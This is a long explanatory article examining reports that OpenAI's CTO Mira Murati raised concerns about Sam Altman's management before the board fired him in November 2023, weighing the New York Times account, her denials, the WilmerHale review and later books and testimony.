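# Mira Murati's concerns about Sam Altman before his firing from OpenAI

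## The November 2023 firing and the Times report of March 2024

Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board made her interim chief executive the same day. She spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, and he had his job back by 22 November. The public knew only about her role during those five days until 7 March 2024, when the New York Times reported that she had gone to directors with concerns about Altman in the weeks before they fired him, and that she had earlier raised such concerns with Altman himself in a private memo. Murati disputed this description of her role. Two books and a lawsuit have since added to the record, but accounts still differ on what she said, whom she told, who initiated the discussions, and what effect they had.

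### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise capital, with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit stayed in charge, and its board was the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023). The directors' job was to pursue the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that is generally smarter than people) benefits all of humanity, and they did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into the company but had no seat on the board. At Meta and Google, by contrast, a special class of voting shares leaves the founders in control, as the Associated Press pointed out in Newsday (2023).

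OpenAI's board had six members in mid-November 2023. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who neither worked at OpenAI nor held equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* remarked that six was very few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Three other directors (the investor Reid Hoffman, the Neuralink executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd) had left earlier that year.

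Those departures shrank the board from nine members to six, so a majority now took four votes instead of five. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove a director without warning. Altman and Brockman would hardly vote against themselves, so the four votes had to come from Sutskever and all three independent directors.

Murati was not on OpenAI's board, so she could have influenced its decision to fire Altman only through what she told the directors. That influence could still have been large, because the independent directors did not work in OpenAI's offices and depended largely on executives to learn how Altman ran the company from day to day.

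### Five days in November

The board fired Altman on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November. Every director except Brockman attended, and Sutskever delivered the news. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) takes this sequence from a post by Brockman. He learned in a separate call shortly afterwards that he had lost his board seat, and he quit the company that night. The public statement cited a "deliberative review process" and the board's conclusion that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated, and OpenAI declined to provide one when reporters asked.

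In the same statement, the board named Murati interim chief executive. She was 34, originally from Albania, and had come to OpenAI from Tesla in 2018 (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2023, *OpenAI’s 34-year-old CTO Mira Murati was briefly at the center*). The directors called her "exceptionally qualified" and noted that she already led the company's research, product and safety work. She was the obvious deputy, and a board with no private knowledge of her views might well have picked her, so the appointment does not by itself show that she and the directors had an understanding.

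She held the post for two days, during which she championed the effort to reinstate Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter's guide to the main figures. Hinchliffe and Abrams cite a Bloomberg report that she was negotiating to bring the two men back in a different capacity, an attempt that failed. Late on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

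On Monday morning Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. Their letter told the directors to resign and complained that they had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", according to the text reproduced in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Gulf News' *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed* listed Murati among the signatories, along with Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

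The directors gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, and Murati became chief technology officer again. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out over the winter.

### What the Times reported

Murati's visible acts that November all supported Altman, from the negotiations to the signature and the public messages of solidarity. The press had mostly looked for the cause of the firing in boardroom disputes, such as a quarrel over a paper Toner had co-written that praised the safety approach of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and criticised OpenAI's. In December 2023, though, the Washington Post reported that complaints from senior employees had been a major factor, and in March 2024 the Times named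 Murati as someone who had made such complaints.

The Times published "Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster" on 7 March 2024. Mike Isaac, one of its reporters, announced the article on Twitter, writing that Murati "approached the board with concerns about Sam Altman's leadership" in the weeks before the firing. In the same post, Isaac (2024) wrote that OpenAI would conclude its investigation and name a new board within days.

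The Times report's central claim is that Murati approached some members of the board in October 2023 and told them about Altman's way of managing people. Isaac's summary refers more broadly to "the board", a difference that matters because Altman and Brockman were both directors. The word "approached" also implies that Murati initiated the contact, whereas she says the board asked her for feedback.

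According to this account, Murati said that Altman would first charm people, telling them what they wanted to hear so that they would back his decisions. If they disagreed or took too long to decide, he would start undermining them. This complaint concerns how he treated colleagues, whereas the board's public reason for firing him was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". A chief executive can manipulate colleagues and still be truthful with directors. To support their stated reason, the directors would have needed to conclude that Altman handled them in the same way, or to have other evidence about his dealings with them.

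Then there is the memo. Murati told the directors that she had at some earlier point sent Altman a private memo setting out concerns about his behaviour, and she shared some of its details with them. Readers often compress this into a claim that Murati wrote the board a memo about Altman, which is not what the Times reported. She wrote to Altman. The directors heard from her, later, that the memo existed and what some of it contained, and the article contains no claim that they read it. An executive who writes privately to her boss about his management is giving him criticism and a chance to act on it, whereas the same text addressed to the board would be a complaint over his head. The confusion is easy to fall into because Sutskever did write a memo for the directors that autumn. (Whether Murati's memo to Altman is the same thing as a set of written criticisms dated September 2022, which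 became public at a trial in 2026, is a separate question.)

According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), Sutskever brought directors similar worries about manipulative behaviour by Altman at about the same time in October, and both executives said Altman had created a toxic working environment. The directors feared that the pair would leave if nothing changed, and that other talented people would follow. Their fear does not establish that Murati threatened to resign or made her staying conditional on Altman's departure. But firing Altman led nearly the whole staff to threaten to leave.

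The individual claims support only a weaker reading of the headline's "pivotal role", in which directors who were already uneasy made up their minds after a senior colleague of Altman's described the same pattern that Sutskever had described. They don't support the stronger reading, that Murati set out to have Altman removed. They include no statement that she asked for his dismissal or knew that it was coming.

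### How good the sourcing is

The reporters attributed their account to unnamed people with knowledge of the board's discussions. That description would equally fit a director, or a lawyer or adviser whom a director had briefed. The reporters did not quote the memo or any other document, such as minutes or messages.

The strength of the evidence varies from claim to claim. A source from the board would know firsthand what directors feared in October and what Murati told that source in person. The account of Altman's behavior passed from Murati to whoever listened to her, and then possibly through someone else, before it reached the newspaper. The sources also knew of the memo because Murati had mentioned it. They could confirm that she had, but hardly its full contents or what Altman thought of it.

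The Times reported that it was unclear whether Murati and Sutskever had offered specific examples of the behaviour they described. Examples matter because a general description of a manipulative boss is hard for a board to check and hard for the boss to answer, while dated incidents can be checked against emails and other witnesses' accounts. The Wall Street Journal had partly answered the question for Sutskever in December 2023, when it reported that he cited roughly 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

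The directors who had fired Altman also had an interest in this account. By March 2024 they had lost the fight, and WilmerHale was about to deliver its findings to a board they did not control. If two of the company's most senior executives had brought them serious complaints, the firing looked much less like a whim. Murati herself concluded that former directors were shifting the blame to her. Their interest does not make the account false, but it is a reason to want a document or a second witness in a different position, and the Times article offered neither.

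Later testimony supported the Times's unnamed sources on Sutskever's conduct. His lawyer had denied on the record in 2024 that Sutskever approached the board about Altman. In May 2026, Newsday reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that Sutskever had confirmed writing the board a memo in 2023, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Newsday also reported Toner's testimony that Sutskever's reaching out to her had been a starting point for the decision to fire Altman. This suggests that the unnamed sources knew about the board's business in October 2023. It does not show that they described Murati's conversations correctly, since they could have been right about Sutskever and still overstated Murati's role.

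### The Startup Fund

The Times report gave the OpenAI Startup Fund as another reason for the directors' distrust, one that did not come from Murati. OpenAI launched this venture capital fund in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies. By May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments, and its portfolio included the legal software maker Harvey and the video editor Descript. Altman had once called it a "corporate venture fund", which would normally mean that the corporation owns it. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) revealed on 15 February, three weeks before the Times report, that the legal owner was Altman, not OpenAI or its nonprofit.

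In a venture fund, the limited partners put up most of the money, and the general partner controls the fund and chooses its investments. This fund's limited partners were outsiders, including Microsoft, and Altman held the controlling position. A spokesperson told Axios that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to get started, and added, "We have always intended for this to be temporary." Fortune (2024) reported that regulatory filings showed Altman owning more than 75% of the fund, and the company replied that he would receive no financial benefit from it.

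That reply addresses money, but the directors' worry, as the Times described it, was about control. Some of them felt that the arrangement got around the accountability that the nonprofit structure was meant to impose, and they had confronted Altman about it. The fund's owner decides where its $175 million goes, even if he takes no profit. Axios asked what would have happened to the fund if Altman had stayed fired, and whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping it. OpenAI did not answer.

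Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's later account, also says the directors were surprised to learn that he owned it. If these accounts are right, his failure to tell them fits the board's public explanation more closely than anything the Times attributed to Murati, because it concerns his candour with the directors.

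Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund is also the best-documented part of the story. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) describes a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, dated 29 March 2024, which recorded that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch. In a statement carried by Quartz, OpenAI repeated that the original structure had been temporary and had involved no personal investment by Altman. The directors therefore had at least one documented reason for concern that did not depend on Murati's word, which limits how much of the decision the Times report can attribute to her.

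## How Murati and OpenAI responded

Murati responded to the Times report in three places, and her responses differed slightly. Her lawyer gave the newspaper a statement for the article. On the evening of 7 March 2024, San Francisco time, she posted a note to staff on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and Isaac made it public almost immediately. The next day she posted the note on X (formerly Twitter) with a new opening paragraph. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted both versions in full in his newsletter, thezvi.

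In the note, Murati told colleagues that she was frustrated with people who seemed to want to "cause chaos". She wrote that she and Altman had a "strong and productive partnership" and that she had "not been shy about sharing feedback with him directly". She also wrote, "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam", which conflicts with the Times article. Individual directors had approached her for feedback, she wrote, and she had given them "all feedback Sam already knew". She said this did not make her responsible for the firing or a supporter of it. She still found the old board's actions "perplexing", and said she had fought them "aggressively" and worked with the rest of the company to get Altman back.

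Her best-known accusation is in the paragraph she added on X, not in the staff note. She wrote that the previous board was trying to "scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims" to save face. She did not explain how she knew who the newspaper's sources were. She called the claims misleading, which is a weaker charge than calling them false.

### What she denied and what she conceded

Murati denied going to the board with feedback about Altman or supporting what it did. She conceded that she had given Altman her criticisms and had repeated them to directors before they fired him. The Decoder's updated headline, that Murati "says she was not involved" in the firing, was broader than what she had written.

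In her note, Murati did not mention the private memo reported by the Times, although her remark that Altman already knew her views is consistent with her having sent him one. She did not dispute the newspaper's description of her complaint, and she did not name the directors who contacted her or give a date.

The lawyer's statement was narrower than the note. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) describes it as a denial that she had reached out to the board in an effort to get Altman fired. That denial could be true even if she had gone to directors on her own initiative, as long as she wanted them to restrain Altman and not dismiss him. In the note, Murati denied reaching out to give feedback at all. Only this broader denial contradicts the Times report, because the Times never claimed that she had asked for Altman's dismissal.

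### Who approached whom

Both sides agree that Murati and some directors talked about Altman before the firing and that she was critical of him, but they disagree about who started the conversations.

If Murati went to the directors unprompted, her complaint may have been what first made them question Altman's leadership. If they went to her, they already had questions about him, and her answers could only confirm or deepen their doubts. If the note is accurate, she did not start the process that led to the firing, though her answers might still have been decisive.

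Mowshowitz thought the two accounts could both be literally true, though he allowed that either side might be lying. For example, a director might have called Murati to talk about the company in general, and she might have brought up Altman. The director would then remember that she raised the subject, while she would remember that the director called her. Or a director might have asked first, and Murati might have come back later with more. A message or a calendar entry could have settled the matter, but neither side produced one in March 2024.

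Murati's account is first-hand and on the record. But she had strong reasons to play down her part, because she still reported to Altman and was writing to employees, nearly all of whom had threatened to resign in support of him. Kahn and colleagues, citing unnamed current and former employees, report that suspicion of her began on the day of the firing. At a company meeting that day, staff asked the executives when they had learned of the board's decision. All the others had found out when the board announced it, but Murati said the directors had told her 12 hours earlier. Some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him.

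A board might give roughly twelve hours' notice to someone it wants to take over the next day, so the notice Murati received is poor evidence that she helped plan the firing. It does show that she knew before Altman did. Her promise at the same meeting to push for his reinstatement, along with the other executives, supports her claim that she fought the decision, at least once it was public.

### Replies from OpenAI, Altman and Sutskever's lawyer

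In a statement to the Times, OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, emphasised that the senior team, led by Murati as interim chief executive, had asked for Altman's return in November, as had most of the staff. She said the company would wait for the findings of the independent review. The statement does not show what Murati had told directors in October, because she could have criticised Altman then and still wanted him back in November.

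Altman declined to comment to the newspaper, though only he could have confirmed firsthand that he had already heard everything Murati told the directors. After the review ended, he thanked her on X for "our strong partnership and her leadership during the drama", which was close to her own phrase. He did not mention a memo. He also apologised for how he had handled a situation with a former board member who he had believed was harming OpenAI. Mowshowitz took this to mean Toner.

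Sutskever's lawyer told the Times that claims that Sutskever had approached the board were "categorically false", a stronger denial than anyone on Murati's side made. Toner later contradicted this, testifying that Sutskever had reached out to her. The contradiction does not show that Murati's denial was wrong, since hers was more detailed and came with an admission. But it is a reason for caution about flat denials from that week that someone had approached the board.

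After the review, former directors Toner and McCauley issued a joint statement that did not mention Murati or the Times report. They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The complaint that the Times attributed to Murati was also mainly about manipulation, but Toner and McCauley did not say whose evidence they had in mind.

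### The WilmerHale review

On 8 March, the day after the Times report, OpenAI announced the findings that Wong had promised. A special committee of Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale in December to conduct the review (OpenAI, 2023). According to OpenAI's March announcement, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and others.

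The company published a summary of a few paragraphs, which the special committee released. It contains these findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing. Concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors did not.
- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges", and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
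- They acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.
- They were within their authority, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI also announced several governance changes, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees.

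The summary does not name Murati. Its closest reference to her role is a line about "management and governance issues that had been brought to the prior Board's attention", which does not specify who raised the issues or whether a director had asked about them. That wording is equally consistent with the Times report and Murati's note. The lawyers interviewed executives, among others, but OpenAI did not name those executives, so the announcement does not establish that Murati was one of them.

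Two of the findings are still relevant to the dispute. The reference to internal management challenges supports the newspaper's general account that directors worried about how Altman ran the company, as well as how candid he was with them. If the directors acted without a full inquiry, they had not thoroughly checked what Murati and Sutskever told them. Murati wrote that Altman knew her criticisms, and he may well have, but he had no chance to answer them as grounds for his dismissal.

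There is probably no full report that could settle Murati's part in the affair. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report. But people involved in the review told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, for their April 2026 New Yorker investigation *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, that WilmerHale never wrote one. The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally, and Taylor told the magazine that after those briefings there had been "no need for a formal written report".

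The New Yorker also spoke to six people close to the inquiry who alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said that employees held back because they doubted the lawyers would protect their anonymity. Lawyers who had worked on the review defended it as independent and comprehensive. The complaint about anonymity is relevant to Murati because any executive who spoke frankly to the investigators about Altman did so while working for him.

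### Her departure in September 2024

Murati stayed for another six months and kept to the position she had taken in March. *OpenAI’s Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk* (Kopytoff, 2024) reported that at a Fortune dinner in June 2024 she criticised the board that had fired Altman, saying that under the old structure the directors "didn't have accountability to anybody but themselves". She added that OpenAI now had more experienced directors.

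Murati resigned on 25 September 2024 to "create the time and space to do my own exploration" (Fortune, 2024). Her farewell note was warm about both the company and Altman (ABC News, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). Altman told staff that she had told him of her decision that morning. He called her "instrumental" to OpenAI's progress in a letter excerpted in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024). Two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their exits the same day, and Altman said the three had decided independently.

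Murati's departure is weak evidence about what happened in October 2023. In March, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had put the chance that she would leave or lose standing by the end of the year at 75%, and Mowshowitz had argued that her treatment would be the best sign of what Altman believed she had done. By that test, her exit looks like a delayed penalty, and Kahn and colleagues found employees who speculated that Altman considered her disloyal. But these were guesses about his state of mind, and the same reporters described other strains, including hurried model launches and conflicts between Brockman and her teams. Murati's spokesperson denied that burnout or management struggles had played any part and said that she had left after "big wins". In May she had also presented GPT-4o, the company's most prominent launch of the year, which would be an unusual assignment for an executive being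 pushed aside.

### "I stand behind all of it"

By April 2026, Murati was running her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. She told the New Yorker, "The board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing." She said everything she had shared was accurate and added, "I stand behind all of it."

This account matches the 2024 note on who made the first move. In both, the board asked and Murati answered. Her telling the same story as Altman's subordinate and later as his competitor is only slight evidence that it is true, because it suited her both times to be seen as answering a director's question rather than plotting.

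Murati presented the criticism differently in 2026. In 2024 she had stressed that Altman had already heard it, then immediately described how hard she had fought for him. In 2026 she vouched for its truth, and the words the magazine quoted include no praise for him and no objection to the firing. The two statements are compatible, since she could give directors an accurate and damaging account of her boss and still think they were wrong to dismiss him. But the later statement narrows what she could have meant by "misleading claims". If the Times described her complaint about Altman correctly, she has now stood by it, and her remaining dispute with the newspaper is over who approached whom and who deserved the blame.

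Elsewhere in the same New Yorker article, Farrow and Marantz write that Murati had given Sutskever material for his memos, which is harder to reconcile with her 2024 note. Sutskever was a director as well as her colleague, so her claim that she never reached out to the board holds only if he asked for the material. Her colleagues also could not have guessed from a remark about "feedback" that she had given him material.

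Murati explained her efforts to reinstate Altman more fully in June 2026, at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports her saying that she acted quickly once she realised the board's decision might be catastrophic for the company and could break it apart. She said OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement, an argument about the company's survival that doesn't depend on her opinion of Altman. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* summarises her complaints about how the board handled the firing: looking back, she would have pressed for more information, more transparency and a better transition plan. When the interviewer asked whether she still trusted Altman, she avoided the question and talked about the lack of structural checks across the industry.

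## The accounts in Keach Hagey's and Karen Hao's 2025 books

For a year after the Times report, the public record of Murati's part in the firing consisted mainly of claims by unnamed people and her denial. Two books published in May 2025 added detail: *The Optimist* by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and *Empire of AI* by Karen Hao, who used to work there. The Journal published Hagey's account of the firing as an extract on 28 March 2025, and The Atlantic ran an adaptation of Hao's in May.

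### Hagey's access

Hagey conducted more than 250 interviews for *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman, according to *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a blog post that draws on a podcast interview with her. Altman was unwilling to talk to her at first but eventually did. In April 2025 he wrote on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two of the books coming out about them, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance.

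Altman's cooperation makes it harder to dismiss the book as his opponents' version of events. But much of what Hagey reports about the firing concerns what the directors knew and feared, so her sources probably included people close to the old board. In thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz presumed that Murati was also a source, though he said he had only public information. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

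### How Toner came to talk to Murati

The directors had doubts about Altman before they heard from Murati. In the summer of 2023, one of them learned by chance of something odd about the OpenAI Startup Fund, and the board took months to find out that Altman owned it. Not long afterwards, Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she talk to Murati. He shared his own concerns about Altman with Toner only after she had heard Murati's. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* gives this sequence in a summary of the excerpt.

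The Times reported that Murati approached directors, while Murati said that directors approached her. In Hagey's version, Sutskever sent Toner to Murati. This is consistent with Murati's denial, at least as far as Toner is concerned, but the denial leaves out Sutskever's part. He is unlikely to have sent Toner without some idea of what Murati would tell her. Murati's denial is true only in a narrow sense if she and Sutskever had agreed on the plan beforehand. If he acted on his own, she was just answering a director's questions.

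In other summaries of the excerpt, Murati takes the initiative. Mowshowitz wrote that she "came to the board with a litany of complaints", and *OpenAI Saga Part 4* says she brought screenshots to the board independently of Sutskever. Al-Sibai's version deserves more weight because it specifies who suggested the conversation and fits Toner's later testimony that Sutskever had reached out to her. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had dealt with her "not too frequently" that year before they discussed Altman's management.

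### Brockman and the head of human resources

Murati told Toner that she considered Altman's management style toxic. The Times had reported this complaint in general terms and could not establish whether she had given examples, but Hagey's book includes some.

For example, Brockman, who was OpenAI's president but reported to Murati, went around her to Altman when they disagreed, and she held Altman responsible for allowing it. Brockman also chaired the board that supervised Altman, so Murati could not have raised this problem with the full board without Brockman hearing it. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, the directors decided to remove Brockman too after Murati reported that he was undermining her authority. The Times report had connected her only with Altman's dismissal.

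Another example is how Altman reacted when Murati gave him feedback. He began bringing OpenAI's head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and did so for several weeks, until Murati said she would not take her feedback to the board. Al-Sibai writes that Altman insisted on this arrangement until she promised, whereas The Decoder writes more mildly that she decided not to share her concerns.

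The episode looks like pressure because it ended when Murati agreed to keep the matter from the directors, the only people with power over Altman. The presence of someone from human resources is not sinister in itself, since a chief executive in a serious dispute with a subordinate might want a witness or some help. Very few people could have known first-hand what Altman and Murati said to each other about keeping the matter from the directors.

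The allegation dates from before the firing. Sutskever's memo had a section called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", which discussed Diane Yoon, OpenAI's head of people, attending meetings between Murati and Altman. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he had never spoken to Yoon about these events, and that he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". His memo and Hagey's account may both come from Murati alone.

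If the episode happened as Hagey describes it, it supports Murati's statement that Altman already knew the feedback she gave directors. It also makes her position in March 2024 more awkward, because she had told Altman she would keep her criticism from the board and went back on that when she talked to Toner, no matter who placed the call. That would have given her another reason to stress that the directors had come to her.

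### Murati's screenshots and the directors' silence

The Times reported that Murati and Sutskever had each brought similar worries to the directors at about the same time. Hagey found that they had also shared evidence. Sutskever collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other misconduct by Altman, and screenshots from Murati's Slack account backed up most of them. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that "most or all" of the screenshots in his memo had come from her.

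The directors therefore had less independent corroboration than two senior complainants would normally provide. A screenshot of something Altman wrote is good evidence no matter who saved it, but Sutskever relied on Murati for much of the story around the screenshots. He also had his own grievance. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Altman had promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. The company lost months of work to the conflict, which led Sutskever to start looking for a way to replace Altman.

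How much Murati helped prepare the case is less clear. The Decoder reports that she and Sutskever spent months gathering evidence, and Al-Sibai writes that both of them sent the directors long PDF files. Sutskever testified that he wrote and sent the memo himself, at the independent directors' request. He thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown Murati the finished document, but had no definite memory of doing so. His testimony suggests that she was his main source of material but not a co-author.

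After the directors fired Altman, employees wanted reasons, but the board offered only its phrase about candour. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece quoted, Hagey writes that the directors felt they could not divulge that Murati had given them some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's failings as a manager. They had also "banked on Murati calming employees while they searched for a CEO". Instead, she led her colleagues in a revolt. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said that the executive team would otherwise quit.

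Hagey's most important addition on the effect of Murati's complaints is her claim that the directors could not make their best case in public without exposing Murati. The Times had reported that Murati's conversations helped bring about the firing. If Hagey is right, they also helped undo it. Murati's support for Altman that weekend also deprived the directors of the person they had expected to hold the company together.

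Mowshowitz noticed a gap in the explanation that the directors stayed silent to protect Murati. By his summary, they asked her to become interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. Protecting her as a source was a reason not to name her to employees or reporters, but it didn't justify withholding their reasons from her. They could also have described some of Altman's conduct towards the board without mentioning her. The explanation reflects rather well on the directors, who are its most likely source, so it is safer to treat the wish to protect Murati as only part of the reason for their silence.

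If they really told her so little, Murati may have been sincere when she called their actions "perplexing". She may never have thought of her complaints as grounds for firing Altman. According to the blog post *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, she said she had expected the board to get him an executive coach, not to replace him with her. A blog post is weak evidence of someone's intentions, but that expectation would explain how Murati could give directors damaging evidence against Altman and then fight to bring him back.

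### Sutskever's answers about Hagey's text

At Sutskever's deposition for Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer on the OpenAI side, read him two sentences from the Journal excerpt of Hagey's book and asked whether they were true.

Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for a time when "the board dynamics" would allow Altman's replacement. Sutskever said this was correct, explaining that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" and that a rapid series of departures had produced one. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible before.

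The other sentence described Sutskever as astounded by the staff's reaction after the firing, because he had expected them to cheer. He corrected this, saying, "I had not expected them to cheer." He said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

Both sentences describe Sutskever's thoughts, and Hagey wrote them without interviewing him for the article. She was right about his waiting but overstated his expectations. These are only two sentences, and neither concerns Murati, so they can't show whether Hagey's accounts of the human resources episode and the directors' reasons for silence are accurate. Her overstatement does suggest some caution about her more confident sentences on people's feelings.

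Some readers then extended the testimony to Murati. One social media post, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI The Battle of the Board Ilya's Testimony*, claimed that Sutskever had "plotted over a year with Mira" to remove Altman. Eddy had asked how long Sutskever himself had been considering Altman's removal, and Sutskever's answer did not mention Murati.

### Hao's account of Murati

*Empire of AI* is a history of OpenAI that also covers the wider harms of the AI industry. Hao drew on about 300 interviews, as well as correspondence and internal Slack messages. More than 90 of the people she interviewed were current or former OpenAI employees, including executives. OpenAI and Altman did not take part, although Altman did speak with Hagey for her book.

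Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, write that Hao's book places much of the responsibility for the firing on Murati and Sutskever, whose concerns were "at the heart" of the board's decision. In their summary, the pair then acted too slowly and failed to win over other important executives. In this account, Murati was a partner in an attempt to depose Altman. Hagey's material is compatible with a more limited role, in which Sutskever wanted Altman gone and Murati mainly wanted him to behave differently.

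Hao is also the source of the harshest words about Altman attributed to Murati. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites the Atlantic adaptation of Hao's book as reporting that Murati said in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". The complaints in the Times report concerned how Altman treated colleagues, but this remark is about whether he should lead OpenAI's central project at all, a concern that an executive coach might not have resolved.

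According to Nolan, Murati made her remark to "staffers". Nolan sets it beside a remark by Sutskever, who said he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Sutskever was speaking to three board members, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which reproduces long passages from the adaptation. Because the two quotations appear together, a reader could easily assume that Murati was addressing the directors too. Slashdot's passages contain nothing about her conversations with directors, so they don't show what she told them, when, or whether they had asked.

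If Murati was talking to colleagues, her remark is evidence of what she thought but not of what the board knew. It is also hard to reconcile with the "strong and productive partnership" she described in March 2024. If she said it to a director, the Times report understated her role, because telling a board that you are uncomfortable with the chief executive's leadership of its main mission is close to recommending a change. Hagey's account of Sutskever's call to Toner is more useful for establishing who started the conversations.

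Hao also found that earlier colleagues had complained of manipulation. Nolan reports from the book that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic, described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The Amodeis now run a competitor, so they aren't neutral. But the similarity between their complaints and Murati's makes it less likely that hers came only from a personal falling-out.

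### Ordinary misconduct or AI safety

Hao connects Altman's behaviour to AI safety. According to the passages on Slashdot, Sutskever believed by mid-2023 that this behaviour was slowing research and "eroding any chance at making sound AI-safety decisions". Altman also seemed to be trying to get around safety procedures to move faster, and the directors had discovered that he had not been forthcoming about a breach of the deployment safety board's rules.

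Mowshowitz read Hagey's excerpt very differently. He argued that the directors fired Altman for "ordinary CEO misbehaviors": lying to and mistreating employees, and misleading the board or withholding important facts. In his view, Altman's allies had invented the story that the firing was a plot by people worried about AI catastrophe, or by effective altruists, a philanthropic movement in which that worry is common. He objected to Hagey opening with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman about such people's influence at OpenAI, because readers might take it as the explanation for the firing. The Decoder led its summary with that dinner and concluded that the excerpt strengthened the case that safety concerns had been central.

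Hagey's explanation is closer to Mowshowitz's. In an interview that TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* summarises, she spoke of "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and of specific occasions when the directors felt misled. The excerpt also supports Mowshowitz on motive. It contains no sign that the directors wanted to halt OpenAI's research, and they relied heavily on evidence from Murati, the executive in charge of getting its products built. Mowshowitz has a stake in the answer, though, because he fears AI catastrophe and thinks that Altman's side made the safety movement a scapegoat.

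He goes too far, though, if "ordinary" means that safety had little to do with the misconduct. His own list includes Altman telling the board that the deployment safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved one. A false statement about a safety review is both a lie to the board and a safety problem, particularly at a company whose directors were supposed to put the public's interest ahead of profit. They couldn't supervise the reviews if they couldn't trust the chief executive's reports of the results. Hao's emphasis reflects this better, even if nobody on the board was trying to slow AI down.

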